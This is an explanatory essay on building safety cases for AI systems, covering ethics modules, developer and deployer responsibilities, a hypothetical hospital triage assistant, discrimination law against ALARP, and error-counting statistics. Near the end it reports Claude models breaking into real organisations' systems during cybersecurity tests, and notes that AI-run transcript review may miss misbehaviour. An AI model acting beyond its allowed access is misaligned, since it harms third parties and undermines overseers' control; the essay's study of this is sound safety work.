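The ethics module comes from *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to an imaginary robotaxi service. Porter and colleagues consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Since somebody will always object, only reasonable objections count.

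The writer lists the groups affected and fills in three tables, one each for benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy. Pedestrians near the robotaxis, for example, might get cleaner air but run some risk of a collision and appear on the cars' cameras. The justice module combines the tables to support the claim that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. A fair distribution has to account for existing injustice, so equal treatment may not be enough.

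To support this claim, the writer first shows that no group bears only risk, that the system doesn't unduly constrain anyone's autonomy, and that groups with very little benefit receive compensation, such as retraining for taxi drivers who might lose their jobs. Porter and colleagues assume that an operator that can't meet these conditions shouldn't deploy the system. Next, the writer shows that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities, as it might if disabled passengers couldn't use the taxis. Finally, specialists from several fields and the affected groups, or their representatives, have to agree on the remaining trade-offs.

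Porter and colleagues put discriminatory bias in the module on harm. They accept that people usually see discrimination as an injustice and that it doesn't always cause harm, but they find it more practical to deal with there and think it is plausibly always a possible source of harm. Two of them, Habli and McDermid, later co-wrote *Risk of What?*, which leaves systemic harm out of safety. This disagreement matters less in a safety case with an ethics module, because reviewers have to look at discrimination whichever heading it comes under.

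Porter and colleagues admit that they don't yet have clear ways to measure most of the things in the three tables, and their robotaxi example is only a sketch. In 2025, Habli and colleagues still saw an urgent need for case studies of real AI systems.

### Upstream and downstream

The developer of a general-purpose model and the organisation that uses it each hold only part of the evidence. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the developer's side upstream safety. It deals with what a model can do in general, such as explain how to make a bomb or evade human control. Downstream safety deals with a particular product in a particular place. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force because it may touch frail people. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the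 robot's autonomy before they start work.

A safety standard for cars allows engineers to assess a part without knowing how others will use it, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in several other arrangements. Analysing them all was more complex than analysing one actual car, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

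McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream developers could describe the typical ways a model fails, and downstream engineers could then work out what each failure would mean in their own setting. They call this proposal speculative and think it needs further research. Chemical engineers use a similar method when they ask what would happen if a flow were missing, excessive or of the wrong substance. In a hospital, an AI model might leave out a symptom, invent one or attach it to the wrong patient.

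They also expect different regulators to review different parts. A maritime regulator can judge AI that plans a ship's route but lacks both the legal powers and the capacity to judge risks beyond shipping. National AI regulators could deal with risks that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

### Starting from the people affected

Porter and colleagues fix the main structure of the argument in advance, then involve the people affected in filling it in. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) prefer to work from the bottom up. A project team first reflects with the people affected on which values matter and what they mean in that setting. It then acts on the answers and justifies the result with claims and evidence, repeating these steps throughout design, development and use.

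Starting early helps expose choices that are hard to notice later. Burr and Leslie mention software meant to predict which children are "at risk". Its developers might define this as being taken into care within six months of a visit from child protection services. Families and social workers could dispute that definition before anyone trains a model. A later test might show that the software predicts removals accurately without revealing whether it misses children in danger who aren't removed. But working from the bottom up could lead two hospitals to structure their cases so differently that a regulator would struggle to compare them.

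*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) sketches a fairness case for software that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The software's developers selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records, filled gaps with averages from other patients, and judged the results using the default measures in their statistics package. Kaas and colleagues want a justification for each choice. For example, if poorer patients' weight were missing more often, filling the gaps with the average would make those patients look more like everyone else than they are.

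Kaas and colleagues also ask who will check that the software stays fair once it is in use. A hospital might leave this to clinicians because they are closest to the software, but they may not see its overall performance, and the checking could distract them from their patients. The hospital would have to show that clinicians can do the job and that giving it to them is fair. The sketch is a useful list of claims and the evidence they need, but it isn't yet a finished case and gives no error rates for different patient groups.

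### A triage assistant

Suppose a hospital builds a triage assistant on a general-purpose model. Patients arriving at the emergency department type their symptoms into a tablet. The assistant suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor and advises them on what to do while they wait, such as whether to take a painkiller. A nurse confirms the urgency. The model's developer has thousands of other customers.

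| Claim | Owner | Evidence | What the claim relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits and risks are fairly distributed among patients | Hospital board | Waiting times and missed emergencies for each group; a record of what patients' representatives accepted | The two patient-safety claims below, and the developer's claim about weapons |
| The assistant doesn't miss urgent cases more often among patients with limited English | Hospital's clinical safety lead | Tests on past cases, split by language; the same figures after launch | The developer giving notice of changes to the model; nurses having time to overrule it |
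| The risk of injury from wrong advice is tolerable, and the hospital has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable | Hospital's clinical safety lead | Doctors' and pharmacists' reviews of sample answers; incident reports | The developer's account of typical errors; correct medication records |
| The risk of the model helping someone build a weapon is acceptably low | Model developer | Capability tests; experts' attempts to get round the safeguards; monitoring for misuse | The hospital keeping the safeguards on and restricting access |

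The hospital can't test the weapons claim itself, so it has to cite the developer's evidence. That evidence may no longer apply if the hospital retrains the model on its own records, because retraining may weaken the safeguards that the developer tested. And if the developer replaces the model, the hospital's own test results describe a version it no longer uses.

Whoever owns a claim can't always fix the problem. If the assistant misses urgent cases because the model learned too little from people with limited English, the hospital can measure the failure but can't retrain the original model. It could still provide interpreters, send those patients straight to a nurse, or stop using the assistant.

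A second AI model could check the advice, but McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If the hospital used another copy of the same model, both copies could approve the same dangerous dose.

The claims can also conflict. Some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents. A farm worker who has inhaled one may arrive sweating and short of breath, and type the product's name into the tablet. If the developer's filter wrongly classifies this as a question about chemical weapons, it may block the conversation, and the patient gets no advice or urgency rating. Stricter filtering would strengthen the claim about weapons but weaken the claim about patient safety. A reviewer who read both claims could ask the hospital to send every blocked conversation straight to a nurse.

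### Whether a strong module can hide a failed one

In a properly constructed argument, good evidence for one claim can't make up for a failure in another. For example, thorough testing for weapons risks doesn't help patients with limited English. But a writer can still hide a failure by making a claim too general.

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 660 urgent cases. It misses 30 of 600 patients who speak fluent English, or 5%, and 9 of 60 with limited English, or 15%. Overall it misses 39 of 660, or 5.9%. A claim that it misses fewer than 6% would be true, even though it misses patients with limited English at three times the rate of fluent speakers. The separate claim in the table shows this difference.

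Porter and colleagues require only that a system cause no unjustified harm, and they accept that large benefits can sometimes justify a risk. A hospital that had cut the average wait by an hour might also use this allowance to excuse the missed emergencies. The justice module should prevent that, but it may not if the same managers write both modules.

People can also hide a failure by not mentioning it. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems wrote the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, found that BAE left hazards "Open" or "Unclassified" and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team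 and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, came away with the impression that the work was ready to sign off.

Modules alone wouldn't have prevented this. Goal Structuring Notation has a mark for claims that still need support, and a regulator could refuse to accept the overall claim while any claim still had that mark. The rule would help only if writers used the mark honestly or an independent reviewer checked the evidence behind each module.

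### Who settles the trade-offs

The hospital could set the assistant to treat more patients with limited English as urgent. Suppose it would then miss three of the 60 instead of nine, but other patients with minor complaints would wait an average of ten minutes longer. More testing can make these figures more accurate, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is worth it.

Porter and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a procedure adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants go back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. The most vulnerable groups should be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, should keep powerful participants from dominating. Patients and nurses might accept the ten minutes,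 or suggest that the hospital pay for more interpreters.

But the procedure has no clear fallback if the participants can't agree. One group that finds every option unpalatable could block a system that would save lives. The hospital's board would probably then have to decide, and the safety case should record who objected and why.

The procedure is even harder to apply to weapons. People in other countries bear a small risk from misuse of the model but gain nothing from faster triage in this hospital. Taken literally, the rule that no group may bear only risk would forbid the hospital from using the model. The hospital could answer that its use adds almost nothing to the risk because the model already exists, but every other customer could give the same answer. Porter and colleagues leave open how widely to count people as affected. A government is better placed than a hospital to weigh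 the model's total benefits against a risk to people elsewhere.

### Length, paperwork and confirmation bias

Separate modules could still add up to a case that is too long to read. Porter and colleagues' robotaxi sketch has six groups that might bear risk and about eight types of hazard. For each combination, the writer needs claims about the kind of hazard, its likelihood, its severity and how the operator will monitor it. If every hazard affected every group, the harm module alone would contain

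6 × 8 × 4 = 192 claims

Many combinations wouldn't apply, but a real service would have more specific hazards than the sketch.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers", according to the Nimrod review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which documents had become too long and obscure and their writers lost sight of the overall picture in the detail. The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Its other recommendations included making them succinct and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

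The Nimrod case is a warning about long safety cases, but only indirect evidence against broad ones. It was about physical danger and still missed one, so attention to fairness can't have been the cause. If a safety case were divided into modules, a weapons specialist could read the developer's evidence without reading about waiting times. The board would still need a short summary of every unresolved hazard and the main disagreements, because few of its members would read all the modules.

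Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general criticism in 2011 that people arguing that a system is safe may look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She and other critics also found little evidence that safety cases work, and she said that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson objected that Leveson gave no source for the accident rates and that North Sea data didn't support them. Wilkinson was not a neutral reviewer, having helped develop Britain's safety case system for offshore oil and been the main designer of Australia's offshore safety authority. But Wilkinson accepted that there was little evidence that safety cases work, partly because major disasters are rare and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. A 2003 literature review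 had found some evidence that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards better. Some companies had thought about their operations systematically for the first time while writing a safety case.

Wilkinson also argued that detailed rules have the same problem, since following them doesn't show that a system is safe. Leveson had cited the good safety record of American nuclear submarines, but the US Navy runs a small number of similar designs, whereas oil platforms differ greatly. General-purpose AI is more like the platforms, because the same model can be used in many different products.

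Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias was that a skilled regulator must challenge each case, which is a weaker defence where no such regulator exists. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a separate team could present a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. For the triage assistant, the hospital could pay a team to look for patients whom the assistant serves badly. That team would have a reason to find failures that the main authors might prefer to miss, though its report would also give the board more to read.

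### One case or several

The hospital and developer could instead write separate cases and state the interfaces between them, as ONR's 2026 draft expects for nuclear safety, security and environmental protection. The developer would agree to give notice before changing the model, and to list the model's typical errors and the subjects its filter blocks. The hospital would agree to keep the safeguards on, restrict access and report suspected misuse. These agreements could also expose the pesticide problem if someone compared the list of blocked subjects with the reasons people come to an emergency department.

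Separate cases have practical advantages. A developer could write one case about weapons and let thousands of customers cite it. Reviewers could work within their own expertise and legal powers. The developer could also show a government institute sensitive test results, such as ways to get round the safeguards, without sending them to every hospital. Patients' representatives don't need those details, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with security.

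A single case adds an overall claim that somebody has to accept or reject. Without that claim, the safety team could approve the assistant because its average error rate is low, and the fairness team could approve it because the hospital has promised more interpreters. If the hospital later cut the interpreters' budget, both teams might leave their approvals in place. Separate cases would need a coordinator with the authority to stop the project, and that person would do much the same job as whoever signs the ethics module in the BIG argument.

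For the triage assistant, missed emergencies, wrong advice and the fair treatment of patients belong in the same case, because the same tests support several of these claims and a change that helps one group of patients can lengthen another group's wait. The weapons evidence can stay in the developer's own case. The hospital needs a reference to it that gives the model version, the conditions of use and the deadline for the next review.

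## Whether discrimination can be judged by the tests used for accident risk

Safety engineers accept the risk of an accident once it is low enough and reducing it further would cost far too much. Discrimination law usually asks whether someone treated a person or group wrongly, and it is no defence that the total harm was small. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a council let people of state pension age swim for free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords ruled in his favour in 1990, although the council had meant no harm and he had lost only 75p.

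If the ways of judging discrimination and accident risk are incompatible, a developer can't cover discrimination in a safety case just by adding it to the hazard log. The developer would also need a different rule for deciding what is acceptable.

### ALARP and the law on discrimination

Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. With few exceptions, mainly for age, the employer can't defend this by pointing to the benefits. An employer discriminates indirectly by applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, as a minimum height does for women. The employer may keep such a rule if it can show the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

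This defence is quite similar to ALARP. ONR tells its inspectors that ALARP comes down to asking what more an operator could do to reduce a risk, and why it shouldn't do it. A tribunal hearing a claim of indirect discrimination asks whether the employer could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. Under both tests, the organisation has to justify itself, and both can apply before any harm occurs. For ONR, a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough, and the Equality Act covers rules that would put a group at a disadvantage.

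| | ALARP | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs justifying | Any foreseeable risk to health or safety | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | A common rule that disadvantages one group |
| Comparison with other people | Unnecessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Possible defence | The next measure would cost grossly more than it gains | Almost none | A legitimate aim and proportionate means |
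| Role of cost | Central, though the operator's wealth is irrelevant | None | Relevant, but saving money can't be the only aim |

Another duty in the Equality Act is even closer to ALARP. Employers and service providers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, such as installing a ramp, and the cost affects what is reasonable. The organisation's resources also matter, whereas ONR holds rich and poor operators to the same standard.

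The main difference is that a test of equality compares one group with another, while a test for accident risk does not. An operator can make everyone's risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still leave one group with twenty times the risk of another. However, an organisation can pass a test of equality by making things worse for everyone else. For example, if a hospital's software misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men, the hospital could equalise the rates by missing more in men, which would never help it meet ALARP. A developer that used only one of these tests could therefore miss a serious failure.

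ONR takes some account of who bears a risk. It expects operators to consider each group exposed and to check whether a safety measure creates new risks. ONR may also consider the need to protect vulnerable groups when it decides how to act, but it treats that need as a matter for its own judgement, separate from whether the operator has met its ALARP duty.

### A driverless fleet

Suppose a country of 50 million people, one million of whom use wheelchairs, replaces its human drivers with a driverless fleet that drives 20 billion miles a year. Road deaths fall from 10 to 6 per billion miles, but deaths among wheelchair users, which are included in those totals, rise from 1 to 2, perhaps because the software learned from too few images of wheelchairs.

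| | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, everyone | 200 | 120 |
| Deaths a year, wheelchair users | 20 | 40 |
| Yearly risk of death for a wheelchair user | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Yearly risk of death for anyone else | About 1 in 270,000 | About 1 in 610,000 |

The result depends on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths in total | Pass |
| No one's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 10,000, ONR's basic safety level for people near a nuclear site | Pass |
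| ALARP | Fail if the operator has refused a reasonably practicable fix |
| No direct discrimination | Probably pass, if the cause is a lack of training images |
| No unjustified indirect discrimination | Fail if the operator could have protected wheelchair users without giving up the other benefits |
| No vulnerable group at greater risk than before | Fail |

The limit on individual risk doesn't help much here, because wheelchair users are still well below it even though they now run about 25 times the risk of other people.

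ALARP is more demanding, because the operator couldn't refuse a fix on the grounds that the fleet already saves 80 lives. Suppose better detection would cut deaths among wheelchair users from 40 a year back to 20. If each death avoided is worth £2 million, the fix is worth £40 million a year, and with a disproportion factor of ten the operator could refuse it only if it cost more than £400 million a year. But if the only available fix cost £1 billion a year, the operator could refuse it and leave the risk to wheelchair users doubled.

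A tribunal considering indirect discrimination would look at the same fix. Saving lives on the road is a legitimate aim, but poor detection of wheelchairs does nothing to advance it. An operator that refused a £50 million fix would fail both tests. If the fix made cars brake so suddenly that more people died in other crashes, the operator would have a good defence under both. The tests are most likely to give different results for the £1 billion fix, because cost alone can't justify indirect discrimination.

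A wheelchair user hit by one of these cars might not be able to bring a discrimination claim. The Equality Act's rules on services mainly protect people who use or want to use a service, and a pedestrian crossing the road isn't the operator's customer. A public body that licensed the fleet would have equality duties, but the operator might not owe any to pedestrians. This weakens the argument that safety cases can leave such problems to discrimination law.

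### Safety as a set of constraints

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen discuss a similar case, in which automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. They argue that some of the people affected will object even though total harm has fallen, and that the definition of safety should reflect this.

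The automated vehicle industry often uses a test called "positive risk balance", which its vehicles pass if they cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen would instead call a vehicle acceptably safe only if it meets a set of constraints. One of these would normally limit total risk. Others could limit the risk to particular people, require the vehicle to obey traffic law, or rule out a pattern of harm such as a transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. They want patterns of harm to count as well as individual events, because an injury that seems minor on its own may be one of many that fall on the same people.

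One of Koopman and Widen's real examples comes from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is weak evidence that companies shifted risk onto poor residents, since they note that the district also has some of the busiest emergency services in the country. More emergency calls mean more chances for a robotaxi to get in the way. A fairer comparison would divide the incidents by the number of emergency calls and robotaxi trips in each district.

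Koopman and Widen also criticise ALARP, which they think may be both too strict and too lax for immature technology. It can require reductions in a risk that people already accept, and it can be satisfied even when no practicable measure would make the risk acceptable. ONR's separate limits on individual risk partly address the second criticism, but they don't help the wheelchair users, whose risk doubled but stayed well below the limit.

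Someone has to choose the constraints, and the choice can be difficult. A ban on the fleet would save 20 wheelchair users a year but lead to the deaths of 100 other people. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion and don't say how to choose between constraints when stakeholders disagree. A regulator might allow the fleet on condition that the operator fixes the detection within a year, or require lower speeds near hospitals and care homes until then. It would still have to explain to wheelchair users why they should accept the extra risk for that year.

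### Unequal performance that injures people

For some products, unequal performance is a physical danger. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and skin pigment can distort the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with laboratory blood tests in hospital patients. When the oximeter gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% from white patients. A doctor who trusted the reading could withhold oxygen from someone who needed it.

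As with the triage assistant, an average can hide the problem. If Black patients provided a tenth of the measurements and white patients the rest, the overall rate would be about 4.4%, close to the rate for white patients alone. The traditional definition of harm already covers an untreated lack of oxygen, so a safety engineer can include it by reporting results for each group, without needing a theory of justice.

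In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people, instead of ten, and compare results across skin tones. It has since cleared new products whose makers advertise better performance. A new Philips sensor has a typical error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). The FDA has also cleared a Medtronic processor designed to give more consistent readings. These are encouraging signs, but a single error figure for a mixed group doesn't show that the errors are equally small for everyone in it.

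Better products also change what is reasonably practicable. ONR doesn't usually accept less protection than established good practice provides. Under the same rule, hospitals would find it harder to justify buying an oximeter that works poorly on dark skin once reliable alternatives were widely available.

Pedestrian detection raises similar problems. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on images of real streets and found that the share of children they missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. A car takes many images each second and may have other sensors, so it has more than one chance to notice a child, and the result doesn't mean that cars would hit children that much more often. But it does give developers good reason to test whole vehicles with child-sized dummies.

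Discrimination law would be a poor substitute for the tests used for accident risk. The British rules on services don't protect under-18s from age discrimination. Such laws would also miss an example from Koopman and Widen, in which software trained on too few people in yellow clothing fails to recognise a construction worker. People in yellow jackets often stand in the road, but they aren't a protected group.

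### Hazard analysis applied to social harms

Several researchers have tried to extend safety engineering methods from injuries to social harms. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and asked for their first impressions of two methods (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022).

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst breaks a product or process into functions and works out how each could fail. The analyst scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how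 they might come about. STPA can therefore identify possible accidents in which no component breaks.

The interviewees valued the structure of both methods. They worried that FMEA ignores the social setting, that STPA reduces social life to crude proxies, and that neither would work well for a model with no defined use. One said it is often impossible to know whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely. Some asked whether they should protect the company's interests or those of users and society. The practitioners found the methods plausible, but nobody carried out a full analysis, so the interviews don't show that the methods prevent harm.

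Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and applied STPA to three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. STPA defines a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so the analysis could include a baby's death, a breach of patients' privacy and a loss of diversity in images. *E-LENS* (2025) similarly counts "loss of fairness" as a possible loss. Analysts can easily include these losses, but STPA doesn't determine how much privacy to give up for a faster diagnosis. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, and that there is no such agreement about many AI harms.

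More recently, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They worked with eight people from the city government, civil society organisations and the municipal ombudsman, who handles residents' complaints. Their STPA listed both wrongful denial of benefits and the inability to contest a decision as losses.

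In one of their scenarios, the software uses out-of-date records, a busy caseworker accepts its mistaken recommendation, and a resident loses money she is entitled to. She complains, but the city deals only with her case and never notices that others have the same problem. In its own assessment, the city said that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, but it also said that nobody tracked the error rate, so the claim isn't evidence that the rate is low. The scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence in the assessment that the software had violated fundamental rights.

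The right to contest a decision is hard to fit into ALARP. A resident may have a legitimate complaint about an unexplained refusal even if the refusal was correct and did her no harm. The ombudsman's staff were also the least convinced by the system maps. One said that their work concerned "the human interest" and that the maps represented a completely different way of thinking.

### Scoring unfair treatment

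In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted an older form of hazard analysis and tried it on hiring at a machinery company and a public university. They found 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the university, including job descriptions written for a favoured candidate and tired reviewers. Most came from people and procedures rather than AI.

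The staff who reviewed the results found most of the hazards realistic. The company's representative agreed that a CV's layout could influence reviewers but rejected the proposed remedy, a standard application form, as too impersonal. University staff pointed out that some personnel decisions happen outside the formal process, and the analysis hadn't covered those. Only three staff took part, so another group might have judged the hazards differently.

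Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes, and only 7 of the 15 hazards at the company and 6 of the 14 at the university were found by both. This is a good reason to use more than one analyst, but it doesn't show that fairness is unusually hard to analyse. Safety engineers may also overlook different hazards from one another, and Broccia and colleagues didn't run the same exercise on physical accidents.

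Analysts can't use the risk table to decide whether a difference in treatment is justified, which is the question a tribunal would find hardest. They rate each hazard's impact and likelihood, and the table converts the ratings into a level of risk. If they consider a difference intentional and justified, they rate its impact as "none", which makes the risk "none" too. For example, a company may need an extrovert for a sales job, or may only think it does. The analysts have to decide which is true before they can enter a score.

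The table also rates a "critical" hazard as only a medium risk if it is rare, even though that category includes possible violations of the law. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what is acceptable, because an employer that openly rejects one woman for her sex has broken the law even if it never does so again. Broccia and colleagues avoided this problem by proposing a remedy for every hazard, whatever its score.

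### Fairness measures that conflict

A numerical limit may not avoid these judgements. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI from 257 papers, 367 of them about fairness. Only 213 of the 791, or about 27%, came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of where to set a threshold. The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or dataset, to harm that users later experienced.

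Under a common rule of thumb from American employment practice, a selection process is suspect if a disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The invented hiring tool shortlisted 300 of 1,000 CVs with men's names and 240 of the same 1,000 with women's names. It passes, because 240 is exactly 80% of 300. Yet the names alone caused the difference, which is about as clear a sign of direct discrimination as a test can give.

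A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool predicts which applicants would do a job well. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 500 are suitable, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B could afford the training. The tool gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
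| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

Suitable applicants are equally likely to be shortlisted in either group, and the same share of each shortlist is suitable. But group B's selection rate is 40% of group A's, and an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. Shortlisting 500 people from group B would equalise the selection rates, but at most 200 of them could be suitable, so the suitable share of that shortlist would fall to 40% or less.

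More accurate prediction would reduce some of the gaps, but an imperfect tool can't close all of them when the groups differ in this way. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *T* the share of suitable applicants shortlisted, and *V* the share of the shortlist that is suitable. The share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted, *F*, is then

*F* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × *T*

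If *T* and *V* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *F* must differ too, unless the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person or never shortlists a suitable one. A developer therefore has to decide which inequality matters most for each use. For a cancer test, it might be the difference in the share of cancers missed. For a loan, applicants may care more about the difference in how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid.

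Accident limits also involve a choice, since ONR sets separate targets for individuals and for large accidents. But an operator can usually meet several of those targets at once by making a plant safer, whereas a developer who makes one fairness measure equal may make another less equal.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about facts. If developers can usually close a gap in performance at modest cost, ALARP and the law on indirect discrimination will seldom give different results, because a developer who leaves the gap open will fail both tests. Researchers could collect known cases, such as oximeters and pedestrian detectors, and record the size of each gap, the cost of the cheapest fix, and whether the fix made the product worse for anyone else. They could also have safety engineers and discrimination lawyers assess the same systems separately, then compare which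 faults each group finds and which systems it would approve.

Data cannot settle whether equal treatment is a limit on what people may do or one benefit to weigh against others. British law combines the two views, forbidding almost all direct discrimination but allowing indirect discrimination when there are good reasons for it. Developers could make the same distinction. For a hiring tool, they could use hazard analysis to look for unfair treatment, then treat any effect of an applicant's sex as a fault and require a justification for other gaps between groups. For physical harm, they could combine ALARP with a limit on the risk to each group. For the driverless fleet, legislators would have to set that limit, deciding how much extra danger wheelchair users may face so that fewer people die overall.

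## What evidence can show about frequent harms and rare ones

Legislators who set a limit on the danger to wheelchair users could consult accident figures, but nobody has such figures for AI models helping people build bioweapons. This may be a reason to keep everyday and catastrophic harms in separate safety cases. A reviewer could demand measurements for everyday harms but would have to rely on less direct evidence for catastrophes.

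### Counting errors

Suppose the triage assistant gives wrong advice to 10% of men and 12% of women. To detect this gap, the hospital needs enough patients for it to stand out from chance. The usual formula for the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if the true rates were equal, the hospital would wrongly report a gap only 5% of the time. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power: the hospital would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. For 10% and 12%, the result is

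7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

A department that sees 150 men and 150 women a day would have enough patients in under a month. Doctors would then have to check almost 7,700 answers, which at five minutes each would take about 640 hours. With only 1,000 people in each group, the hospital would miss the gap about 70% of the time.

Small groups are harder to study. If 5% of patients have limited English, the hospital needs about 2,200 of them, and so about 43,000 patients altogether, to detect the same gap. In the earlier invented test, the assistant missed 9 of 60 urgent patients with limited English and 30 of 600 who were fluent. That is good evidence of a gap, but the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 21 percentage points.

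The formula also works only if the hospital finds out about every error. A patient wrongly reassured by the assistant may collapse at home, and an applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn why. Even a company that keeps detailed logs can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access.

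Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search overlooked some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This count is much better, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so Anthropic may still have missed misbehaviour that Claude doesn't recognise.

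A hospital that doesn't record patients' first language can't compare error rates by language. It could guess the language from patients' names, but wrong guesses would make the gap between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people in each apparent group belonged to the other, true error rates of 10% and 12% would appear as 10.4% and 11.6%. The hospital would then need about 10,700 people in each group to detect the gap.

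A count also applies to only one version of a system in one place. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that a repair can introduce a new fault. If a supplier replaces the triage model, the hospital can repeat its count of a frequent harm within a month or two, but a count of a very rare harm would take too long to finish even once.

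### The rule of three

If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p* after a clean record, a statistician can ask which value of *p* would have made that record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three.

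| Limit to demonstrate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
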